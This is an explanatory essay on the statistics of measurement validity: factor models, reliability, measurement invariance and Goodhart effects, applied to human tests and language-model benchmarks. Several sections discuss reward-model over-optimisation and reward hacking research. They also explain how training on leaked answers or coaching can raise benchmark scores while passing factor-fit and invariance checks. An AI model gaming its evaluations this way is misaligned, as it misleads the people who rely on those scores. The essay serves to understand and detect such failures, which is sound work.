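Reliability is the share of the variance in a score that is not random error. Classical test theory, the older approach that Borsboom criticised, defines a person's true score as their average over endless repetitions of a test in which earlier answers never affect later ones. Nobody can test people this way, and Borsboom describes the requirement as "intermediate brainwashing". It is much easier with a language model, since a tester can give it the same problem in a thousand separate sessions. But the average may have little to do with the construct, since a model that has memorised the answers to a benchmark will also get a very reliable score.

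For a total of several tests that depend on one factor, Bollen gives the squared correlation between the total and the factor as

(sum of loadings)² / [(sum of loadings)² + sum of the remainders' variances].

This formula treats everything specific to a single test as error. The three tests above have loadings that sum to 2.1 and remainders with variances of 0.36, 0.51 and 0.64, so the result is 4.41 / 5.92, or 0.74. Ten tests with loadings of 0.7 would give 0.91, and fifty would give 0.98. (Bollen gives 0.94 and 0.99 for this example, which don't follow from his formula.) A total is therefore reliable only if the loadings are high or there are many tests, but the formula is the same whatever the factor is.

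Donald Campbell, of Campbell's law, and Donald Fiske introduced two further requirements in 1959. Convergent validity means that different methods of measuring the same construct agree, so the measures all load strongly on one factor. Discriminant validity means that measures of different constructs do not agree too closely. Each measure should load on its own factor and hardly at all on the others, and the factors should correlate well below 1.

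A researcher would hope to find three mathematics tests that load at 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 on one factor and at zero on another, and three reading tests with the opposite pattern. If one mathematics test instead loaded at 0.3 on its own factor and 0.7 on the reading factor, its scores would mostly reflect how well people had read the questions. If all six tests loaded strongly on a single factor, the mathematics tests would agree with one another, but there would be no evidence that they measured anything more specific than the reading tests did. The tests also have to use different methods, since three multiple-choice tests may share a factor only because some people are better at multiple choice.

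### Reflective and formative models

So far we have assumed that the quantity causes the scores, as in the causal account of validity. Psychologists call this a reflective model. In a formative model, the scores instead make up the quantity. Bollen's example is the time someone spends in social interaction, which consists of time with friends, time with family and time with coworkers.

Reflective indicators should correlate because they have a common cause, and a researcher who drops one still measures the same thing, though less precisely. Formative indicators need not correlate, since someone who spends every weekend with family may see less of their friends, but an index of social interaction that left out family would measure something else. An extra hour with friends adds to a person's social interaction, whereas learning the answers to one reasoning test doesn't improve their reasoning.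 The Texarkana contractors, who said the test scores were the goal, were in effect treating a reflective measure as a formative one.

Bollen notes that nearly all measurement in psychology assumes reflective indicators, often without anyone checking. Confusion is especially likely with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies the most. For the three tests above, the first principal component is

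0.60*x*₁ + 0.58*x*₂ + 0.55*x*₃.

The principal component accounts for 66% of the total variance in the scores, while the factor accounts for 50%. The component accounts for more because it is a weighted sum of the scores, including the part of each that is peculiar to one test. For the same reason, it can't explain the scores. If leaked answers raise the first score by 10 points, the component rises by 6 points simply because that score is part of the sum. Borsboom says that the indicators "cause" a principal component only in the way that item scores cause their total.

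Borsboom's main example is the Big Five, the five broad traits into which many psychologists divide personality. Researchers had found that principal component analysis of large numbers of personality scores often returned five components, and some went on to describe these as biological tendencies with causal powers. In 1996 Robert McCrae and colleagues tested that idea with confirmatory factor analysis, in which the researcher specifies the factors and the pattern of loadings beforehand. The five-factor model did not fit, even though psychologists had designed the tests around the five components. McCrae and colleagues concluded that the problem was with confirmatory factor analysis. Borsboom thought the mistake was to treat a summary of the scores as a model of their causes. The traits may still exist, but the components alone are not evidence that they do.

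The share of variance that one factor accounts for is also poor evidence of a common cause. In *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), the statistician Cosma Shalizi generated random tables of positive correlations with no causes behind them. With five imaginary tests, a single factor accounted for 47% of the variance on average, compared with about a third on typical intelligence tests. Positive correlations are enough to produce a leading factor on which every test loads positively.

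But a factor can account for a large share of the variance and still fit poorly. In Shalizi's first table, the factor accounts for 56% of the variance, with loadings of 0.782 on the first test and 0.668 on the fifth. Those loadings imply a correlation of 0.52 between the two tests, but the actual correlation is 0.24. A researcher who checked the fit would have rejected the single factor. So his random tables show that a large share of variance can mislead, but a different example is needed to show that a good fit can too.

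### Thomson's many small abilities

Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist, provided such an example in the 1910s. In Thomson (1916), *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor*, the score on each of ten imaginary tests was the total of certain dice from a set of 145. Of these, 109 counted towards only one test and the other 36 towards several, but none towards more than five. Thomson and his students threw the whole set 36 times, once for each boy in an imaginary class. The correlations between the tests met Spearman's criterion for a general factor running through all ten. Thomson calculated that even a thousand boys would not be enough to distinguish this arrangement from one in which 19 dice counted towards every test.

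Thomson had chosen the overlaps by hand, but in his later model they are left to chance. Suppose the mind contains *N* small, independent and equally important abilities, and each test draws a random fraction *p* of them. Two tests that draw fractions *p*₁ and *p*₂ will share *p*₁*p*₂*N* abilities on average. Their expected correlation is the number they share divided by the geometric mean of the numbers they use:

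*p*₁*p*₂*N* / √(*p*₁*N* × *p*₂*N*) = √(*p*₁*p*₂).

This equals √*p*₁ × √*p*₂, the correlation that a single factor with loadings of √*p*₁ and √*p*₂ would produce. If *N* is 10,000 and three tests draw 64%, 49% and 36% of the abilities, the first two use 6,400 and 4,900 abilities and share about 3,136, so they correlate at 3,136 / 5,600 = 0.56. The other two correlations are 0.48 and 0.42. The three tests had these same correlations when one factor caused all of them. A fourth test drawing 25% of the abilities would also pass the check on products.

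A single factor therefore fits perfectly, apart from small chance variations in the overlaps, which matter less as *N* grows. Thomson's version draws a fixed number of abilities for each test. Letting each ability enter a test independently with probability *p* is easier to analyse and gives much the same result when *N* is large, according to *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), an online notebook. No ability has to appear in every test. If twenty tests each drew half of the 10,000 abilities, the expected number common to all twenty would be about 0.01.

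Thomson warned readers of the 1916 paper not to conclude that general ability is a fiction, because his argument left the question open. In *Measuring mental capacity* (2013), Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary still found his model and Spearman's statistically indistinguishable, though the two are radically different accounts of how the brain works.

### Abilities that help one another

In 2006, van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues proposed a third explanation, called mutualism, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*. They compare the mind to a lake. If some lakes had clearer water, more plants and more fish than others, a factor analysis might find a general factor of lake quality, but a biologist would consider whether the water quality, plants and fish had helped one another.

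In their model, mental processes such as memory and language start out undeveloped and uncorrelated. Let *xᵢ* be the level of process *i*, *aᵢ* its growth rate, *Kᵢ* the limit set by its own resources, and *Mᵢⱼ* the help it gets from process *j*. Its growth is then

d*xᵢ*/d*t* = *aᵢxᵢ*(1 − *xᵢ*/*Kᵢ*) + *aᵢ* Σⱼ *Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ*/*Kᵢ*.

The first part describes growth that slows as the process approaches its own limit, *Kᵢ*, and the second adds the help from other processes. Growth stops when *xᵢ* = *Kᵢ* + Σⱼ *Mᵢⱼxⱼ*, so a process helped by other developed processes ends up above *Kᵢ*.

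Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 processes each, and drew every limit independently. When the processes did not help one another, the final levels were uncorrelated. When they set every *Mᵢⱼ* to 0.05, the correlations were close to 0.5 and a single factor fitted the data well. Solving the equation for these settings gives

*xᵢ* = 0.95*Kᵢ* + 0.19(*K*₁ + *K*₂ + … + *K*₁₆).

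The 16 levels correlate because the sum in brackets enters all of them. Van der Maas and colleagues deny that this sum is a common factor in Spearman's sense. One person may have a large sum because their limits on memory are exceptionally high, another because their limits on language are, and a third because none of their limits is low.

For comparison, they ran a simulation in which the processes did not help each other but their limits correlated at 0.5, as they might if all the limits depended on one biological resource. The final levels again correlated at about 0.5, and a single factor again fitted. In some cases, including the one where all the processes help each other equally, the mutualism model and a factor model imply exactly the same correlations.

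### The case for a general factor

Spearman's original theory held that tests have only one general factor in common, and it failed on larger collections of tests. Later theories put several narrower factors, such as verbal and spatial ability, between the tests and a general factor, which psychologists call *g*. But this hierarchy doesn't rule out mutualism. Van der Maas and colleagues modeled processes that help each other more within four groups than between them. Fitting the resulting data took four factors, which correlated as if there were a general factor above them.

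Defenders of *g* have a better reply to Thomson. In *A Gaggle of g's*, Tredoux (2025) argues that if every small ability can contribute to any test, each one is already part of general ability, so Thomson's model assumes what it was meant to replace. He adds that chance does not create the pattern of correlations, because the fraction of abilities a test draws on is a property of that test, and the effects of random drawing average out.

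The algebra partly supports him. The total of all *N* abilities correlates at √*p* with a test that draws a fraction *p* of them, just as the factor would. If we hold this total constant, the expected correlation between any two tests is zero. Thomson's model therefore contains a quantity that summarises what the tests have in common, but that quantity is formative, because it consists of the abilities and does not cause them. Training that improved a hundred of the abilities would raise scores only on tests that used some of them, whereas an increase in Spearman's factor would raise the expected score on every test that loads on it.

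Other objections to Thomson's model come from evidence about people. The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck pointed out that some very narrow tests load highly on *g*, although one would expect them to use few abilities. Some apparently unrelated tests also correlate more strongly than closely related ones, such as repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards. Brain damage can also destroy one specific skill, whereas Thomson's model predicts general impairment. Van der Maas and colleagues accept that these facts are hard to explain with Thomson's model, which is partly why they looked for an alternative to both models.

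Mutualism predicts that if the processes start uncorrelated and help one another as they grow, the general factor will become stronger during childhood. Gignac (2014), in *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory*, tested this on data from 5,200 people aged 2.5 to 90. The factor became slightly stronger up to about age ten, but much, and perhaps all, of the increase came from differences in how many subtests each age group had taken. Gignac concluded that the data did not confirm mutualism, while noting important limitations. In 2016, Gignac made a separate argument against the theory, and van der Maas and Kan (2016), in *Comment on "Residual group-level factor associations"*, answered with simulations that they said contradicted the argument's main premise.

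The practical evidence for intelligence scores is stronger. An article in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that about half the variance in intelligence scores is stable from age 11 to about 80, and that the scores predict important outcomes in life. An arbitrary summary of unrelated test results would be unlikely to show either pattern. But both patterns could appear if the scores reflected the total of many lasting abilities, or a set of processes that had developed together. The findings therefore support using the scores more strongly than they support the idea that the scores have a single cause.

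Correlations collected on one occasion can't settle whether mutualism or a fixed common cause produced them, however well a factor fits. Researchers would learn more by changing one ability and measuring the others. If practice at memory tasks led to lasting gains in reasoning, that would favour mutualism, provided the practice had not simply taught people to take tests.

### What the scores leave undetermined

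Even if a single quantity did cause the scores, the scores would not fully determine how much of it each test-taker has. Three tests give three equations for each person, but there are four unknowns, the factor and the three remainders. The best weighted combination of the scores accounts for 77% of the factor's variance. Call this prediction *f̂* and the part it misses *r*, so that *f* = *f̂* + *r*. Since *r* is uncorrelated with every score, *f̂* − *r* has the same variance as *f* and the same correlation with each test. It therefore fits the data as well as *f* does, but the two correlate at only a little over 0.5. Some people who are well above average on one would be below average on the other.

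More tests reduce the problem. With fifty tests that each load at 0.7 on the factor, any two versions of the factor that fit the data correlate at 0.96 or more. But this works only if all fifty tests depend on the same factor, and a researcher who adds tests to determine one factor often ends up needing several factors to fit the data.

The unit of the scale is also partly a choice. A factor has no natural zero or unit, as Bollen explains, so researchers usually set its average to zero and its variance to 1, or give it the units of one of the tests. This is no worse than choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Item response theory allows a more drastic change. Replace ability *θ* by *φ* = exp(*θ*) and difficulty *b* by *β* = exp(*b*), and the formula becomes

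P(correct) = *φ*ᵃ / (*φ*ᵃ + *β*ᵃ).

The predicted probabilities stay the same, because the new response curve compensates for the change of scale. But suppose three successive language models have abilities of 0, 1 and 2 on the old scale. On the new scale their abilities are 1, 2.7 and 7.4, so the second improvement, which used to equal the first, is now nearly three times as large. If response curves may take any shape, they can compensate for any other change of scale that keeps the order. Right and wrong answers can therefore show which model is ahead, but someone who claims that progress is speeding up also needs a reason to prefer one scale to another.

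A factor also depends on who took the tests. If a researcher measures the vocabulary, arithmetic and height of children aged from 5 to 15, all three will load heavily on a general factor, which is mostly age. Among ten-year-olds, most of that factor will disappear. Narrowing the range of ability has a similar effect, and the rods of equal length were an extreme case. In a group where the factor has a quarter of its original variance, the correlation between the first two tests from the original example falls from 0.56 to 0.24, though neither test has changed. Likewise, the factor that researchers find by pooling scores from many language models depends on which models they include.

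### Measurement invariance

Comparing groups requires measurement invariance, the condition that equal ability gives equal expected scores in every group or condition:

E(*x* | *f*, group) = E(*x* | *f*).

Without measurement invariance, a difference in scores between groups may come from the test rather than the hidden quantity. In the factor model, invariance requires each group to have the same loadings and the same predicted score at any given level of the factor.

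Researchers can test this separately for each item. They estimate each test-taker's ability from the other items, match test-takers of similar ability across the two groups, and compare their chances of answering the item correctly. With item response theory, they fit the item once with the same difficulty and discrimination for both groups, and again with separate values for each. If the separate values fit clearly better, the item works differently in the two groups.

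Suppose an item has a discrimination of 1.5 and a difficulty of 0 for language models that finished training before a benchmark came out, but a difficulty of −1.5 for later ones. An earlier model with an ability of 0 has a 50% chance of solving the item, while a later model with the same ability has a 90% chance, perhaps because it saw the answer in training. The method can detect this difference only if most of the other items are sound. If the answers to all the items had leaked, the later models would look more able overall and no single item would stand out. Researchers therefore need some items they have independent reason to trust.

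Many studies of human intelligence have instead checked whether the same score predicts the same outcome in each group. Borsboom criticises Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray for inferring differences in intelligence between racial groups on this basis, without testing for measurement invariance. Passing this check doesn't show that a test is fair. In 1997 the psychologist Roger Millsap showed that under realistic conditions, if two groups differ in average ability and the same score predicts the same outcome in both, the test must be biased.

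Suppose two groups have average abilities of 0 and 1, and a test works identically in both, with a reliability of 0.75 within each group. An unusual score is partly luck, so the best estimate of a person's ability lies a quarter of the way from their score to their group's average. Someone who scores 1 therefore has an expected ability of 0.75 in the first group and 1 in the second. If a later outcome depends only on ability, the same score predicts a better outcome in the second group, even though the test is fair. To make the predictions equal, the test would have to favour one of the groups.

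Two years after Millsap's paper, the American standards for educational and psychological testing still described equal prediction as a broadly accepted definition of an unbiased test. A buyer of language models could easily make the same mistake, concluding that a benchmark treats two developers' models fairly because its scores predict usefulness at work equally well for both. If one developer's models are more capable on average, equal prediction is a reason to suspect that the benchmark is biased.

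## How pressure on a proxy separates it from the quantity

The equations for factors and items describe scores that nobody is trying to change. They don't cover a buyer who picks the highest scorer from many candidates, or a developer who trains a model to score higher. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four kinds of Goodhart effect. A regressional effect comes from selecting on noise. An extremal effect comes from pushing the proxy into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. A causal effect comes from an action that changes the connection between the proxy and the goal, and an adversarial effect comes from other people pursuing their own goals.

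### Selecting on noise

Suppose a buyer tests 100 language models and takes the one with the highest score. Each score is *S* = *Q* + *E*, where *Q* is the model's ability and *E* is the error. *Q* and *E* are independent and normally distributed, and both have an average of 0. The standard deviation of *Q* is 1 and that of *E* is 0.5. The variance of the scores is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, so the reliability is 1/1.25 = 0.8.

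The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.508 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected score is 2.508 × √1.25 = 2.80. The expected ability of a model with a given score is

E(*Q* | *S*) = *S* × Var(*Q*) / [Var(*Q*) + Var(*E*)] = 0.8*S*,

which for the winner is 2.24. The other 0.56 is luck. A buyer who could observe ability and choose on that would get 2.51, so relying on the score costs the buyer 0.27 in ability and also makes the winner look 0.56 better than it is.

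If the buyer gives the winner a second test of the same quality, its expected score falls from 2.80 to 2.24. Choosing the highest score is enough to cause this drop, though someone who saw it might suspect cheating. The score is also less useful for comparing the best candidates. In a large pool, it correlates with ability at 0.89 overall, but at only 0.53 among the top 1%.

With 10,000 candidates, the winner's expected score is 4.31 and its expected ability is 3.44, so both the ability and the gap are larger than with fewer candidates. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the most fundamental of the four effects because any inexact measure produces it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which illustrates the effect with the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, describes it as the easiest to correct and recommends using Bayes' theorem. Here that means multiplying every score by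 0.8, which corrects the estimates of ability but leaves the same model in first place. The correction changes the choice only if some scores are noisier than others. For example, a model that scores 3.0 on a test with a reliability of 0.5 has an expected ability of 1.5, well below the 2.24 of the model that scored 2.80.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that Goodhart's original law doesn't seem to be about this effect, and that a definition broad enough to include it would include much else. The objection is fair, since Goodhart described a relationship that broke down, whereas here *S* = *Q* + *E* holds throughout. But someone who sees only a high score and then a disappointing one can't tell which happened, so it is useful to know how large a drop selection alone would produce.

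### Errors with heavy tails

Very large errors almost never occur in a normal distribution. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of an error above a given size falls more slowly than any exponential curve, so we should expect a few enormous errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this can remove the benefit of strict selection when ability and error are independent. If large errors are rare enough and ability has no upper limit, the expected ability of the candidates above a threshold rises without limit as the threshold rises. If the error has a heavy tail, and a sufficiently heavier one than ability has, their expected ability instead returns to the average for all candidates, so extremely strict selection is no better than picking at random.

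This effect can be strong. Suppose the standard deviation of the error is still 0.5, so the reliability is still 0.8, but the chance of an error larger than *x* falls in proportion to 1/*x*³. The expected ability of the higher-scoring of two candidates is about 0.5, but that of the highest-scoring of 10,000 is only about 0.3, and of a million about 0.06. With normal errors, these figures are 0.5, 3.4 and 4.3. Among a million candidates, the largest error is typically around 60 and the greatest ability around 5, so the highest scorer is almost always the candidate with the largest error, and its ability is close to average.

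Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two public reward models, using 30,000 strings of random text and 16,000 pieces of text from a chat model. A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer they would prefer, and developers then train language models to score highly on it. Most of the score distributions looked light-tailed, and one was ambiguous. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them. The reassuring half of the theory also requires errors to be independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues say this seems not to be true in practice.

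In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped the assumption that the goal and the error are independent. If both are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, selecting on the proxy raises the goal without limit, even though the correlation between proxy and goal falls to zero among the highest scorers. They call this benign. In their other example, the error has a heavy tail and tends to be largest where the goal is lowest, and strict selection drives the expected goal down to its minimum. Something similar could happen if models that can't solve a problem produce the strangest answers, and a faulty marking program occasionally gives a strange answer an enormous score.

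### Beyond the familiar range

A proxy can also fail with no noise at all. Suppose that the quality *q* of an answer depends on some feature of it, *m*, such as its length, according to

*q* = *m* − 0.1*m*².

Suppose the quality *q* of a model's answers depends on a proxy *m* according to *q* = *m* − 0.1*m*². In a sample where *m* lies between 0 and 1, the second term is at most 0.1, so a researcher would probably summarise the relationship as *q* = *m*. If a developer then trains the model to increase *m*, its answers will improve until *m* reaches 5, where *q* is 2.5, and then get worse. At *m* = 10, *q* is 0, while the researcher's equation would give 10.

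Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency, because the same relationship holds everywhere but the researcher's model of it is too simple. In their other kind of extremal effect, the relationship itself changes at some point. For example, a wind gauge may read too low above the speeds it was designed for, so the same increase in its reading corresponds to more damage than it did at lower speeds.

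A second test of the same type doesn't expose an extremal effect, because the same systematic error will recur. The buyer of language models could calculate a correction from the original sample, but no one can do that for an extremal effect. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal effects to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and describes extremal effects as harder to anticipate.

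### Over-optimised reward models

Measuring how a proxy separates from its goal requires observing both, and collecting enough human judgements of answers is expensive. To avoid this expense, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its "gold" score as the true quality of an answer. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. As proxies, the researchers used smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, which they trained to predict the labels.

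They optimised language models against the proxies in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, a language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the training process changes the language model itself so that its answers score higher. They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the optimised model gives each answer with the same probability as the original model and grows as the two diverge. For best-of-*n* they calculated it as log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 3.6 for *n* = 100. If *d* is the square root of the divergence, the curves that fitted the change in the gold score were

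*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*) for best-of-*n*, and
*R* = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*) for reinforcement learning.

The coefficients depend on the size of the proxy model and the amount of data used to train it. In the first curve, the gold score peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β* and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using values of *n* up to 1,000, then tested it and found that it still fit up to 60,000.

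During optimisation, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Larger proxy models and more data reduced this fall, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation but showed almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

Selecting on normally distributed noise can't explain the fall, because expected quality would rise whenever the proxy score did. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal effect, for example when a reward model has learned that longer answers are better from a sample where that was true. This is plausible, but the shape of the curve doesn't prove it, since heavy-tailed noise would also bring the gold score back towards its starting point. The experiment also leaves out any difference between what the gold model rewards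 and what people want.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) offered a geometric explanation in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They studied agents that move between a finite number of states by choosing actions. An agent's policy, its rule for choosing, determines how often it takes each action in each state. We can treat these frequencies as the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces. Each reward function corresponds to a direction, and a policy earns more reward the further its point lies in that direction.

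Suppose a walker wants to go north but follows a compass that points north-east. At first, every step also takes them north. Then they reach a straight fence that runs slightly south of east. They can only get further north-east by walking along it, which takes them south. The compass is as accurate as before, but the fence blocks every direction that would take them further both north and north-east. Similarly, training on a proxy reward can improve the true reward until the policy reaches a face of the solid, and reduce it from then on.

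Karwowski and colleagues tested many pairs of true and proxy rewards in small simulated environments, such as grids and trees. In 19.3% of the experiments, optimizing the proxy first raised the true reward and then lowered it. They also proved that knowing the largest possible angle between the directions of the two rewards is enough to stop optimizing before the true reward drops. In the experiments, this prevented every drop but meant missing out on an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment.

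More recent work examines when the decline happens and what limits the gain. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) finds over-optimisation in reinforcement learning, in training directly on people's preferences and in selection among finished answers, and calls it a "structural guarantee". This is too strong, because most of the simulated experiments showed no drop. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four possibilities for methods such as best-of-*n*: the true reward may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise then fall, or fall then rise.

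Khalaf and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they claim that no other pattern is possible for any bounded true reward. Suppose an answer is good if its proxy score is between the 40th and 70th percentiles or in the top 1%, and bad otherwise. The chance that best-of-*n* picks a good answer is 31% for one sample, 35% for two, 12% for ten and nearly 100% for a thousand, so it rises, falls and rises again. The claim holds for best-of-*n* if the true reward has at most one peak as the proxy score increases. The researchers also provide an algorithm that finds the best stopping point using some answers whose true reward is already known.

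Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. They treat the problem as choosing among answers with normally distributed quality, using only *M* comparisons between pairs of answers. If *σ* is the standard deviation of quality, *p* the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt, and *K* the permitted KL divergence, then the expected gain is at most

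*σ*√(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}).

Raising *K* beyond the logarithm therefore can't increase this limit. When data limits the gain, doubling the limit requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly the fourth power, so a thousand comparisons would have to become about a trillion if *p* were close to 1.

They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score that each proxy could reach grew roughly as √(log *M*), which accounted for 99.2% of the variation for the smallest proxy. But log *M* without the square root accounted for 99.0%, so the experiment supports very slow growth more firmly than it supports the exact formula.

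The kind of data matters as well as the amount. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves a limit on the loss from optimising a proxy. The limit depends on how far the proxy is from the true reward on answers like the labelled ones, and on how poorly those answers cover the region that the optimisation passes through. More labels reduce the first quantity. The second can be arbitrarily large if the optimised model produces answers unlike any that people have labelled, and the theorem then guarantees almost nothing.

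### Coaching that the scores can't reveal

Gao and colleagues could plot the gold score because they had decided what would count as the true quality. With a quantity like mathematical reasoning, researchers have only the indicators, and someone may have changed those directly, without changing the reasoning itself.

Pressure on a proxy can separate it from the quantity through causal effects. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a planner uses an accurate model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, but the windmills slow the wind and make the model inaccurate. A simpler case is a teacher who changes pupils' grades, which raises the measure without improving their learning. The teacher could also raise scores on several tests at once by training general test-taking skills.

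We can add coaching to the factor model. Let *θ* be the latent quantity, *λᵢ* the loading of test *i*, *δᵢ* the amount that coaching adds to the score on that test, and *eᵢ* the remainder:

*xᵢ* = *λᵢθ* + *δᵢ* + *eᵢ*.

If four tests have loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, a rise of 1 in *θ* raises their expected scores by those same amounts. If *θ* stays the same and coaching adds 0.8 to the first test only, the gains are 0.8, 0, 0 and 0, which no change in *θ* would produce. In a single test-taker, the remainders could hide this mismatch, but averaging over a large enough group would reveal it.

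Suppose instead that someone coaches for all four tests, and that the coaching raises each score in proportion to its loading, so that *δᵢ* = *λᵢk*. Then

*xᵢ* = *λᵢθ* + *λᵢk* + *eᵢ* = *λᵢ*(*θ* + *k*) + *eᵢ*.

If *k* = 1, the gains are 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the same as if *θ* had risen by 1. The scores depend only on the sum *θ* + *k*, so we can't tell from the scores alone how much of that sum is ability and how much is coaching.

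The usual checks don't detect the coaching, and some give better results than before. Suppose people receive different amounts of coaching, so that *k* has a standard deviation of 0.5 and is unrelated to *θ*. A single factor still fits all four tests perfectly, but that factor is now *θ* + *k*, and a fifth of its variance comes from coaching. The share of the first test's variance that the factor explains rises from 64% to 69%, so the test looks more reliable. A check for measurement invariance also detects no problem, and the same would be true if every answer to a benchmark had leaked.

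If people know a quantity only through these four tests, no analysis of the scores can show whether the quantity has risen or someone has coached the test-takers, however many people take the tests. An operationalist would say there is no difference to find. Anyone who disagrees has to name something else that a real rise would change and check whether it changed.

A fifth test that the coaching could not have affected would distinguish a real rise in ability from higher scores caused by coaching alone. If its loading is 0.6, a real rise of 1 should raise its scores by 0.6, and coaching alone should not raise them. But researchers must have established that loading before the coaching began. Otherwise, if the scores don't rise, a defender of the coached scores can say that the fifth test never measured the ability. The fifth test also stops being useful once people start coaching for it.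 Other evidence could come from work that pupils later do outside any test, or from a record of the lessons, which might show whether they learned algebra or learned to recognise tricks that recur in the tests.

The gains from real coaching will rarely match the loadings exactly, because tricks raise scores most on tests that reward them, and these need not be the tests with the highest loadings. But the match only has to be close enough for sampling error to hide the difference, which is easier when a study has few test-takers. A developer who keeps only the changes that raise scores on every benchmark in a set is also likely to get closer to a match than one who trains for a single benchmark.

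### Other people's goals

In the adversarial kind, someone other than the person relying on the measure causes the failure. The traditional example, which may never have happened, is a reward that the British authorities in colonial India offered for dead cobras. Some people bred cobras to collect it, and in the end there were more cobras than before.

The breeders responded to an incentive, but Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a case with no incentive. A buyer selects models by their score, *S* = *Q* + *X*, where *X* is how much the test overstates *Q*. A vendor wants to sell its expensive models. Let *G* be a model's price minus the average price, and suppose the vendor offers only models for which *G* × *X* is large. These are expensive models that the test overrates and cheap ones that it underrates. The highest scorers will tend to have a high *X*, so the buyer will tend to pick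 expensive models even though the vendor has not altered any scores.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that "adversarial" is too broad to be a useful category. The other categories describe what happens to the relationship between the proxy and the quantity, whereas this one describes who causes it. An adversary can select on noise, push a proxy outside its familiar range or act on the score directly, as the Texarkana contractors did. Training a language model on leaked test answers has the same effect on the scores whether the developer does it on purpose or by accident. The category is still useful for choosing a remedy, because an adversary will respond to the remedy too.

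### Proxy failure and the statistics of validity

John and colleagues propose a general account of "proxy failure" across a range of disciplines. In their account, a regulator pursues a goal by rewarding agents according to a proxy, and the agents then pursue the proxy. The proxy has to be simple enough for both the regulator and the agents to identify and understand. Higgins, Gillett and colleagues replied in *Proxy failure and poor measurement practices in psychological science* (2024) that this simplicity can make a proxy less faithful to the goal, and they gave psychologists' own evidence of validity as an example.

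Psychologists cannot directly observe what they want to measure, so they judge a measure by evidence of construct validity, which is itself a proxy for whether the measure works. Professional standards call for several kinds of evidence, including an argument from psychological theory. Researchers tend to keep the kinds that are easy to report, such as correlations with other measures, and neglect the theory, according to Higgins and colleagues, who call this "proxy pruning". For instance, some researchers have judged a measure of well-being to be better if it correlates more strongly with income, governance and freedom. But researchers have to decide whether "well-being" means happiness, satisfaction with life or something else before they can say whether a measure of it should correlate with these.

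The Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test has 36 items and is widely used to measure social cognitive ability. Researchers usually add up the items and compare the totals of different populations. However, factor analyses of versions in several languages have found that a single factor fits poorly, and one study found different factor structures among ethnic and linguistic groups within the same country. A meta-analysis found that half the estimates of how well the items agree with one another were below the conventional minimum.

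This is good evidence that researchers have compared totals without adequate support, but weaker evidence of a Goodhart effect. To establish a Goodhart effect, Higgins and colleagues would need to show that the validity evidence became less trustworthy as journals and researchers came to rely on it. The test may instead have had these faults from the beginning. The coaching equations show how relying on the evidence could make it less trustworthy. An author who rewrites a questionnaire's items in a shared style may raise the agreement among them, and with it the evidence of validity, without measuring the construct any better.

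The economists Dell and Rambachan (2026) warn in *Construct Validity*, a methods lecture, that a measure may be valid as a passive description but lose that validity once people base decisions on it and others adjust their behaviour. They think AI could make this problem worse because it makes some measures cheap to produce continuously and on a large scale. For example, a program that estimates firms' confidence from their public statements may work well until banks use it to set interest rates and firms begin to write their statements with the program in mind.

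AI also makes it easy to generate alternative measures of the same construct, and Dell and Rambachan warn that researchers may search through them for a result. If a researcher tries 100 measures and keeps the one with the best validity statistics, those statistics will be too high for the same reason that the top score among 100 models is too high. Dell and Rambachan suggest stating in advance what a measure must and must not correlate with, and reporting the results from every candidate that qualifies. Some of the comparison measures should be well accepted and built by a different method. They prefer a few well-measured comparisons to a dense network of doubtful ones, which is a reason to be cautious about Freiesleben's plan to build very dense networks by running more benchmarks.

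### When optimising a proxy does no harm

An inaccurate proxy can still be safe to optimise. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of the true reward plus a constant. Every score is wrong, but the ranking is correct, so the highest-scoring answer is still the best one. Any proxy that always rises when the quantity does also ranks answers correctly. Independent, light-tailed noise is nearly as harmless, because harder selection still finds better candidates, although their scores overstate how good they are.

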